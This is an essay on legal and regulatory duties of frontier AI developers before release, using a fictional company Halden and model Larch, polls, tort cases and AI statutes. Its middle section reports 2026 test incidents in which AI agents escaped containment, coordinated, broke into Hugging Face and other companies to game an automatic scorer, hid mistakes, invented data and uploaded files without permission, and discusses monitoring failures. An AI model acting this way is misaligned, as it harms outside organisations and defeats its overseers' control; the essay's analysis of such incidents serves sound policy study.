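The first layer covers training, so the companies have accepted in writing that their responsibilities begin before release. But the accord has almost none of the enforcement that supporters of the fourth position want. It contains no penalties, and each company chooses its own auditor. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed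 more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord also complicates the view that governments should decide, because Trump, an elected president, decided to leave safety largely to the companies. Halden now has a better claim to a mandate than before, but not a very good one. Congress never voted on the accord. Its text also doesn't mention how much risk the public should bear, and a government doesn't agree to whatever risk a company chooses just by declining to set a limit.

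### What the public says it wants

Two American polls from 2025 suggest that most people would not have made Trump's choice. Between 25 April and 5 May, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed.

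Between 29 September and 5 October, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults about AI that would surpass people. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but Gallup's result supports the same conclusion.

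Legislators can't tell from either poll which rule to write. Gallup told respondents that rules might slow AI down, but not that a delay could mean later cures or a smaller lead over China. Some might have changed their minds if it had. "Proven safe" could mean a few months of testing or a standard that no developer will ever meet.

Polls are also a poor substitute for consent. Even if 80% of Americans had told Gallup that they were happy to take the risk, they could not have accepted it for the other 20%, or for anyone in Brazil. Polls can, however, undermine a claim that the public has already agreed, such as the argument Halden might make that millions of people use Larch and few complain. Someone who uses Larch to write emails has not agreed to the risks of its successor, and when pollsters asked Americans about such systems, most wanted developers to wait.

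## Whether unreleased models harm outsiders

The product view is easiest to defend if models rarely hurt anyone before a company sells them. METR's warnings in 2025 were mostly hypothetical, but models have since broken into the systems of companies that had no part in the work. These cases are few, and almost everything known about them comes from the developers.

### The Hugging Face incident

Developers test how well a model can hack to learn which safeguards it needs. In July 2026, OpenAI was running one such test, ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation from the internet to keep the test harmless.

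According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI adds in a separate technical report that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used somebody's account at another company to store what they had collected. OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

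A safety rule for products would have covered neither of the two models involved. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release and only a few employees used, did most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, but the copies in the test ran without the product's filters.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack or recognise it:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should have had no access.
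- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, staff found that they had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
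- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

It took nine days from the first break-in for anyone to work out whose agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July went off because the agents were also attacking OpenAI. Hugging Face might have worked this out anyway, since its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems, but a smaller victim might never have noticed the attack.

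OpenAI admitted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded faster to early warnings. It usually monitors its models' written reasoning with software, but had not done so in this test. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company also shut down the research model, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

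OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that these could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If 10% of runs had done so under the July conditions, fewer than 0.1% would have in the product's setup. This is reassuring about products but a problem for the product view, because it suggests that the same model can be much more dangerous before release than after.

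### What METR's investigation found

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, while a few refused. Those that joined recognised that the attack was outside their task but went along with it, partly to help their "peers".

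The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

A rule against malicious use would not have protected Hugging Face, because no person meant any harm. This supports the view that developers' duties to the public begin before they release a model.

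METR's investigation had serious limits. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR could not run the research model. It had to rely on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, and mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

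Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, thought the investigation's terms were far too narrow. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't agree to it. The criticism of the scope is fair, and what investigators were not allowed to examine is a bigger worry than whether the evidence was fabricated. The main findings rest on over 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent, and OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence that made it look so bad.

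### Break-ins during other companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

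In the most serious case, a model looking for a fictional company attacked a real one with the same name and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic's count of three affected organisations includes only one of those systems, which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model stole, so the count may understate how many outsiders were affected. An internal research model carried out the third break-in. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

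Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It happened in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and went undiscovered for about seven months. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the later assessment contradicts the July explanation.

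Google's case also involved Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during pre-release testing. Here too, a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that, according to Google, the companies suffered no damage.

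Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, but the public learned about the Gemini incidents only in mid-September. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google did not disclose them until The Wall Street Journal approached it, because it did not consider them examples of misalignment. Whether a model was misaligned matters much less to a company whose systems it entered than to researchers. A duty to report should therefore depend on what happened to outsiders, not on how the developer classifies the incident.

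Much of this record goes back to a single discovery. Irregular did not know that its environment was open to the internet until Anthropic's review, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. If Hugging Face's attackers had been less conspicuous, the public might still not know about the other incidents. This strengthens the case for having governments set the duties, because finding these incidents depended so much on luck and on developers' willingness to look.

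### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources and included both failed and successful attempts. Some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave.

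Ten days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents of its own (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, models training to do office work tried to hide mistakes and invented missing data. In others, agents uploaded files to public websites without permission.

These counts measure different things:

| Count | Source | What it includes | Effect on outsiders |
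|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of incidents | Unnamed sources, in Mills | Problematic behaviour in tests and real use | No total; sources knew of no real-world harm in most cases |
| 6 test runs | Anthropic, in July | Runs that broke into real systems | Three organisations, plus other systems that ran the malicious software |
| About 700 agents | METR | Agents that joined one attack | Hugging Face |
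| 6 incidents | OpenAI, in Fried and Sabin | Concealment, unauthorised communication, use of leaked keys and uploads | Some files became public |

The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, depending on the definition, so "tens of thousands" is wrong as a number of hacks. In their reports on testing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have described break-ins affecting roughly ten outside organisations or account holders in total. Mills also mentions a breach of an Australian government website and 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked online.

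Ten is a minimum, because the developers are still investigating and some victims may not know they were affected. People outside the companies have identified a few cases. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found apparent attempts by AI agents to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The attempts seem to have failed, and Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

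### Comparison with released products

The worst harms people attribute to released products are much more serious than any of these. Families are suing over deaths, whereas no documented break-in by an unreleased model has physically injured anyone. The victims of these break-ins have mostly lost private data and spent time securing their systems. This difference in severity is the best evidence for the product view. Based on the record so far, a legislature that had to choose between protecting teenagers from chatbots and protecting companies from escaped agents would have more reason to protect the teenagers.

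But the comparison is uneven. Chatbots' role in many of the deaths is still disputed, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have admitted the break-ins. Released products also have hundreds of millions of users, so they would likely be involved in more tragedies even if each conversation were very safe. And products get outside scrutiny, which tests mostly did not get until this summer.

The break-ins could also have been worse. One of OpenAI's agents altered a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and proposed merging the change. The proposal was closed, and the change never reached the live service. Many companies download models and data from Hugging Face, so a malicious change might have harmed far more people than the attack did.

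ABC News also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an already released model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. Anthropic says that the model had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The site marked the tip as spam. In this case, as in the others, an AI agent acted on the open internet without enough supervision, which can happen whether or not the model has been released.

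### What the incidents imply about future models

The incidents show that current models can break into real companies when a test is badly contained. OpenAI infers that stronger models would do much worse. It calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and predicts that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities. The inference is reasonable because the same containment failure would be more dangerous with a model that is better at hacking.

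However, containment may improve too. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off that resulted from unusual testing, and expect later disclosures to be less severe. Many security experts told Fried and Sabin that basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. If the experts are right, a modest duty to secure tests would prevent most of the harm, and there would be less reason to slow down AI development. But Mills also spoke to executives and researchers who doubt that companies can anticipate every way around a guardrail.

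These cases give less support to the claim that models seek power for themselves. In the reasoning that METR read, agents that wanted to tamper with their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Anthropic's July review found no model pursuing a goal of its own. Of the three models, only the newest stopped after recognising that its target was real, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. But METR's terms excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so its report can't rule that out.

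None of these incidents involved theft of an unreleased model's weights or misuse by an employee, so the case for a duty to prevent either still rests on argument rather than experience.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be incident data that every developer had to report in the same way. No industry-wide framework currently sets explicit standards for disclosure, as Chen told Fried and Sabin. OpenAI has promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases involving third parties, which outsiders most need to hear about, will generally take longer. After the Hugging Face attack, Texas congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

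Good data would include the number of runs as well as incidents, because ten break-ins in a thousand runs call for a different response than ten in a million. Developers would also need to state whether the model had been released, which safeguards were running, and who outside the company was affected. Researchers could then compare a model's record before and after release.

Independent investigators would need to choose their own questions and test the models involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Investigators could then learn whether an attack like July's came from one badly designed test or from something the model learned in training.

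A record of near misses would help most with predictions about future models, because near misses are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. The alert on 27 June was a near miss, since an agent had misused the test environment but the ExploitGym runs had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. Staff let the test continue. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert to someone with the power to stop the test, Hugging Face might have escaped the attack two weeks later.

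Suppose developers fix their test environments and report everything for two years. If break-ins nearly disappear while models become much more capable, the product view will look stronger, and duties before release could be limited to basic security. If agents keep getting out despite good security, it will be much harder to argue that a developer's special duties should begin only when it has a product to sell.

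## Whether negligence and liability law reach beyond the product

The hospital whose records Larch disabled in May 2027 may be able to sue Halden, even though it never bought anything from the company. Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, applies to nearly everything a company does, including work that never becomes a product. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law will be the main law governing frontier AI development in the United States until lawmakers pass stronger regulation.

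### Negligence towards strangers

To win a negligence case, the hospital would have to prove four things:

- **Duty:** Halden had to take reasonable care not to harm people in the hospital's position.
- **Breach:** Halden did not take that care.
- **Causation:** the lack of care led to the injury, in a way that Halden could have foreseen.
- **Damage:** the hospital suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

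In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer usually owed no duty of care to strangers, so someone hurt by a badly made product could sue only the person who had sold it to them. In a concurring opinion in the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), a dispute about HIV drugs, Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero traces how this changed. New York's highest court held in 1916 that Buick had a duty to make its cars carefully even though it sold them through dealers, because a badly made car endangers whoever uses it. California adopted the same rule in 1934.

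The modern duty is broader still. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and a developer can breach this duty in developing or storing a model as well as in releasing it. In the paper's example, researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The company may have to pay for the damage even though it released nothing. The example was hypothetical in May 2024, but two years later OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face.

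The hospital should therefore be able to establish that Halden owed it a duty. To decide whether Halden breached that duty, a court would consider expert opinion, safety statutes and what other developers do. If Halden ran Larch without the kind of automated monitoring that OpenAI now requires in its tests, the hospital's lawyers could point to OpenAI's rule as evidence that monitoring was practical.

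Halden might not be able to defend itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The paper concludes that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, since courts can use them to judge what is reasonable.

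Causation would be harder to prove. The hospital would have to show that Larch disabled the records and that better containment would have prevented it. Most of the evidence would be on Halden's servers. A court can order Halden to hand it over, but only after the hospital has worked out whom to sue. That could be difficult, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

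If someone stole Larch's weights and used them to attack the hospital, Halden would argue that the thief was responsible. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts now tend to accept this argument only when the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers' own warnings make it hard for them to claim that they could not foresee theft or hacking. But courts have sometimes protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because the courts thought such liability would be bad for society. States could similarly disagree about whether to protect AI developers.

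### Harm from another company's drug

Two California cases about medicines test how far a company's duty extends beyond defects in what it sells.

*T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2017, concerned a woman who took terbutaline, an asthma drug, in 2007 to prevent premature labour. Doctors later diagnosed her twins with autism. The family alleged that the drug had damaged the twins' brains and that its label should have warned of the risk. They sued Novartis, which had once made the branded version, Brethine, but had sold its rights in 2001 and did not make the pills she took.

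The court allowed the case to continue. Federal law required makers of generic versions to copy the brand-name label exactly, and only the brand-name company could strengthen the warning without waiting for approval. Novartis therefore knew that any warning missing from its label would also be missing from every generic label. The duty also added no burden, because Novartis already had to keep its label accurate. The court contrasted this with a case in which it had refused to hold valve and pump manufacturers liable for asbestos in replacement parts that other companies had made and the manufacturers did not control.

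*Novartis* is influential in California but unusual elsewhere. The Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2018) reports that nearly every court to consider such claims has rejected them. The California court also assumed that the family's allegations were true, because it was deciding only whether they could sue.

For AI, the ruling matters most when one company builds on another's model. Suppose Halden publishes Larch's weights with a statement that the model is safe for medical use. A startup uses them to build a medical chatbot and repeats the statement, and a patient is hurt. The patient could argue that Halden, like Novartis, wrote the misleading words and knew that others would pass them on. The argument is weaker than in *Novartis* because no law would have forced the startup to repeat the statement or stopped it from running its own tests.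 If the startup had retrained the model, Halden would look more like the valve makers.

### A safer drug that came late

The plaintiffs in *Gilead* wanted to extend the duty much further. About 24,000 people, according to Justia's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, said that Gilead's HIV drug TDF had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They accepted that TDF was not defective, but complained that Gilead had invented a safer drug, TAF, and stopped developing it in 2004 so that the two would not compete. Gilead resumed work on TAF in 2010 and won approval for it in 2015. It denied knowing in 2004 that TAF was safer.

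An appeal court let the negligence claim proceed in January 2024, but the California Supreme Court reversed on 3 August 2026. It held that a drug maker has no duty of care to users of a non-defective drug when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one. In 2004, Gilead had tested TAF on people only in a two-week trial with 30 participants, 20 of whom took the drug. Most drugs that look promising at that stage fail later. The court also worried that companies would avoid studying alternatives if the results could be used against them in lawsuits.

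In both cases the court applied a list of considerations from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Under California law, everyone has a duty of care by default, and judges use the list to decide whether to make an exception for a whole category of cases. The last column of this table applies some of these considerations to the fictional hospital.

| Question | *Novartis* | *Gilead* | The hospital and Halden |
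|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company foresee the harm? | Yes, because generic labels had to copy its own | No, because early trials could not show which drug was safer | Probably, because agents had escaped from tests before |
| How direct was the connection? | Close | Remote, because it depended on later trials, regulators and doctors | Close, because Halden's own agent did the damage |
| What would taking care have cost? | Nothing extra | Years of trials and, by Gilead's estimate, about $100 million | The cost of isolating and monitoring the test |
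| Was there a duty? | Yes | No | Probably |

*Gilead* would therefore not help Halden much against the hospital. The plaintiffs in that case blamed Gilead for failing to offer something better, whereas the hospital blames Halden for something its agent did. The court said the general duty of care applies to a defendant who has "created a risk".

Halden's lawyers would still quote the opinion, which calls negligence law "poorly suited" to supervising forward-looking decisions based on uncertain data. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* argues that most of the court's policy reasoning applies beyond the facts of the case. Gibson Dunn represented industry groups that supported Gilead, but its reading seems fair. The reasoning could matter if someone sued Halden for choosing to train Larch's successor at all, since a jury would have to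 judge a research decision in hindsight. It would matter less to a claim that Halden left a test environment open to the internet.

The ruling may also help developers who want to delay a release. Suppose Larch's successor gives safer medical advice and Halden spends three months testing it before release. A Larch user hurt during those months might claim that Halden should have released the new model sooner. Under *Gilead*'s reasoning, that claim would fail unless the user could show that Larch itself was defective.

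The court did not decide whether its rule applies outside the drug industry, or whether a plaintiff suing a manufacturer must always prove a defect, as Guerrero would have required. Justice Kelli Evans dissented and accused the majority of giving drug makers "sweeping immunity" from negligence claims, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court finds no liability for delay in marketing alternative* (2026).

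### Liability without carelessness

Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care is not liable for the harm it causes. The law is stricter for a few activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, its owner has to pay, however good the cage was. Weil thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

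When courts decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous", they ask how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Very few companies train frontier models and the possible harm is large, and both facts support Weil's argument. But if basic precautions could have prevented many of the 2026 break-ins, developers can reduce the risk with ordinary care, and negligence law may be enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are reluctant to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous.

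They also note that courts usually stop applying this rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. This kind of strict liability may therefore suit unreleased models better than released ones, the reverse of product liability. In May, before the release, Halden is like someone keeping a tiger at home. It might remain in that position after the release if customers reach Larch only through Halden's servers, but probably not if it publishes the weights.

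Under strict liability, the hospital would no longer have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, but it would still have to prove that Larch caused the damage.

### A developer can't pay more than it has

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion.

If the disaster happened, the victims could take everything the company owned, but no more than that. Its expected payment is therefore at most

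0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

Suppose the company could remove the risk by spending $2 billion on security. Society should want it to, because $2 billion is much less than $5 billion. But a company that cared only about money would refuse, because it would be spending $2 billion to save itself at most $0.5 billion.

Strict liability would not change this, since it makes victims more likely to win but does not give the company more money. The actual payment would probably be even smaller than $500 billion, because much of a developer's value comes from the profits investors expect, and they would expect far less after a catastrophe.

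The problem arises only with very large disasters. If the same model risked causing $100 billion of harm, the company could pay in full, and its expected payment would equal the expected harm. Developers may also take precautions because their leaders don't want to hurt people, but then the public would be relying on those leaders' consciences rather than on liability.

Compulsory insurance would help a little, because insurers have money to pay claims and a reason to check developers' precautions. But no insurer could cover $5 trillion. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Kierans and colleagues explain that the act caps the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get, which helps victims get compensation quickly but does nothing to limit the size of the accident.

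### Weil's answer: charge for the near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts collect money before any catastrophe occurs, by awarding punitive damages (payments on top of compensation) when a model causes a smaller accident that could have become one. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

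In the example above, the company escapes $4.5 billion of expected harm. Suppose that the same security weakness also has a 5% chance of causing a small accident with $100 million of damage. To make up the difference, a court would have to add punitive damages for the small accident of

$4.5 billion ÷ 0.05 = $90 billion.

The company could pay this, and the $2 billion precaution would now be well worth its cost. But the award would be 900 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. It has also let courts consider harm that was likely but did not happen, which helps Weil's proposal, though perhaps not enough to allow a multiple of 900.

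A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and small errors in that estimate would change the award a lot. If the true chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $9 billion.

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges the more basic limit that the scheme can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. The 2026 break-ins suggest that careless testing does produce small accidents, but a model that hid its intentions until it could seize control might produce none beforehand. Weil's article for the Institute for Law & AI adds that liability can't make a leading developer pay for the harm it causes by prompting its rivals to hurry.

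Even so, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks liability should be the main policy because it directly addresses the risk that developers impose on others. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use it mainly to fill gaps until there is proper regulation, and then to support that regulation. By 2026 Ramakrishnan was more pessimistic, calling tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects. A company that investigates a danger creates evidence that it could have foreseen it, so the threat of a lawsuit, like a duty to disclose, may discourage the company from investigating. A possible $90 billion award for a near miss would discourage it further.

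The case for regulation is stronger for very large risks, because a regulator can require the $2 billion precaution before anything goes wrong, even if the company couldn't pay for the damage a disaster would cause.

### Two model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two draft laws for US states to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would declare that a model is a product, settling the argument over whether it is one. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

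| | Product liability bill | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | Developers, distributors and deployers who helped to cause the harm | Only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and control a frontier model |
| What triggers liability | A defective model causes harm | A model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
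| Does the victim have to prove a defect? | Yes | No |
| What a developer can argue | The model was not defective, or someone else altered it substantially and the alteration caused the harm | The model did not cause the harm, the harm was too small, or the developer's contribution was too remote |
| What a developer can't argue | The model acted autonomously or unexpectedly | The same, or that the developer took every reasonable precaution |

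Under the product liability bill, courts deciding whether a model is defective would consider, among other things, whether people could realistically stop it, how well the developer protected the weights, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before deployment. So a law about products could still lead a court to examine much of what Halden did before it had a product. Following industry practice or government rules would not be a complete defence. Developers would also have to keep records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. This would help when the evidence is on the developer's own servers.

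The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that existing liability law is not enough for catastrophes, because victims can't prove a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs.

Neither bill would clearly help the hospital. The ARCH Act probably covers unreleased models, since it makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes. But it describes the dangerous activity as "development, training, and release", and Halden could argue that the word "and" excludes a model it has not released. Also, one hospital's lost records would probably not count as a catastrophe. The product liability bill has no minimum harm, and it counts a company that uses a model itself as a deployer. But it relies on each state's existing product law, which generally concerns things that a company has supplied to someone.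 The hospital might be left with only a negligence claim, which both bills preserve.

The ARCH Act would not solve the problem of limited assets either. It requires no insurance and adds no punitive damages for near misses, whereas Weil wants both. But it makes every developer in a model's history liable for the full harm, so victims could collect from more than one company.

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that these harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A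 developer that had published both documents and killed 100 people through ordinary carelessness would be liable under the ARCH Act but protected under the Illinois bill. The bill would give companies a reason to publish their precautions, but it would remove liability for negligence where the harm is greatest.

### Harms that tort law misses

Negligence law generally imposes no liability for a risk until someone is hurt. If Halden keeps Larch's weights on a badly protected server for a year and nobody steals them, it has been careless but owes no damages. Tort law also gives little support to the idea that developers have duties about systems they have not built, because those systems have not injured anyone.

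Negligence law also rarely compensates victims for pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury to people or property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved away temporarily, and local businesses lost customers. The businesses sued the gas company, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover this kind of loss. If Larch shut down the hospital's computers, a patient who was injured as a result would have a much better claim than a nearby clinic that lost referrals. The hospital's own claim might depend on whether the court treated its data as property. The rule matters for AI because a large cyberattack could cost businesses billions of dollars without physically damaging anything.

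Other harms may be too widely spread to give any one person a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference, which may damage a whole country. When the harm falls on one person, such as someone whose bank password is stolen, the victim may never learn that an AI system was involved.

### What courts have not decided

Courts have little experience with general-purpose models and almost none with unreleased ones. The main open questions are:

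- what a reasonable developer must do to contain a model during training, testing and internal use;
- whether an agent's harmful action is foreseeable if nobody asked for it and nobody predicted that particular action;
- when a developer must pay for harm by someone who stole or misused its model;
- whether training or running a frontier model is abnormally dangerous;
- whether *Gilead* protects AI companies that hold back a safer model.

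US judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. In October 2024, the institute approved a project to set out principles for AI liability based on existing tort law, but these principles will not bind any court. Judges can answer these questions only when someone brings a suitable case and refuses to settle, and most people with good claims do settle, as Megan Garcia did with Character.AI.

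## What statutes and regulators require before release

Courts can usually act only after Larch has hurt someone, but a legislature can impose duties on Halden before then. California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's in stages during 2027 and 2028. The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. All four laws include provisions on the period before release, but they leave large gaps.

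### Four laws compared

The state laws share most of their wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The EU column below includes the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

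| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
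| Do unreleased models and internal use count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed if the model stays internal |
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each model by its release | Same | Same, with the framework due from 2028 | A summary of the training data |
| What it sends to officials | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Same as New York | Under the code, its safety framework and a report on each model |
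| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | The code usually requires outside evaluation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

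In all three states, a developer must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state penalties are small for a company of Halden's size. If Halden had revenue of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation.

The revenue threshold also creates a gap. Suppose a rival lab spends $5 billion of investors' money on training but sells nothing. Without revenue, it doesn't need a safety framework in any of the three states. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. So the laws cover more than products, but they mostly apply to companies that already sell products. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would close this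 gap with federal rules for any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

### What SB 53 requires for internal models

Halden's framework must describe how the company does ten things, three of which directly concern models like Larch in May. Halden must explain how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. If the framework requires a person to approve every training run Larch starts and Halden ignores this, the Attorney General can seek a penalty even though Larch has no customers.

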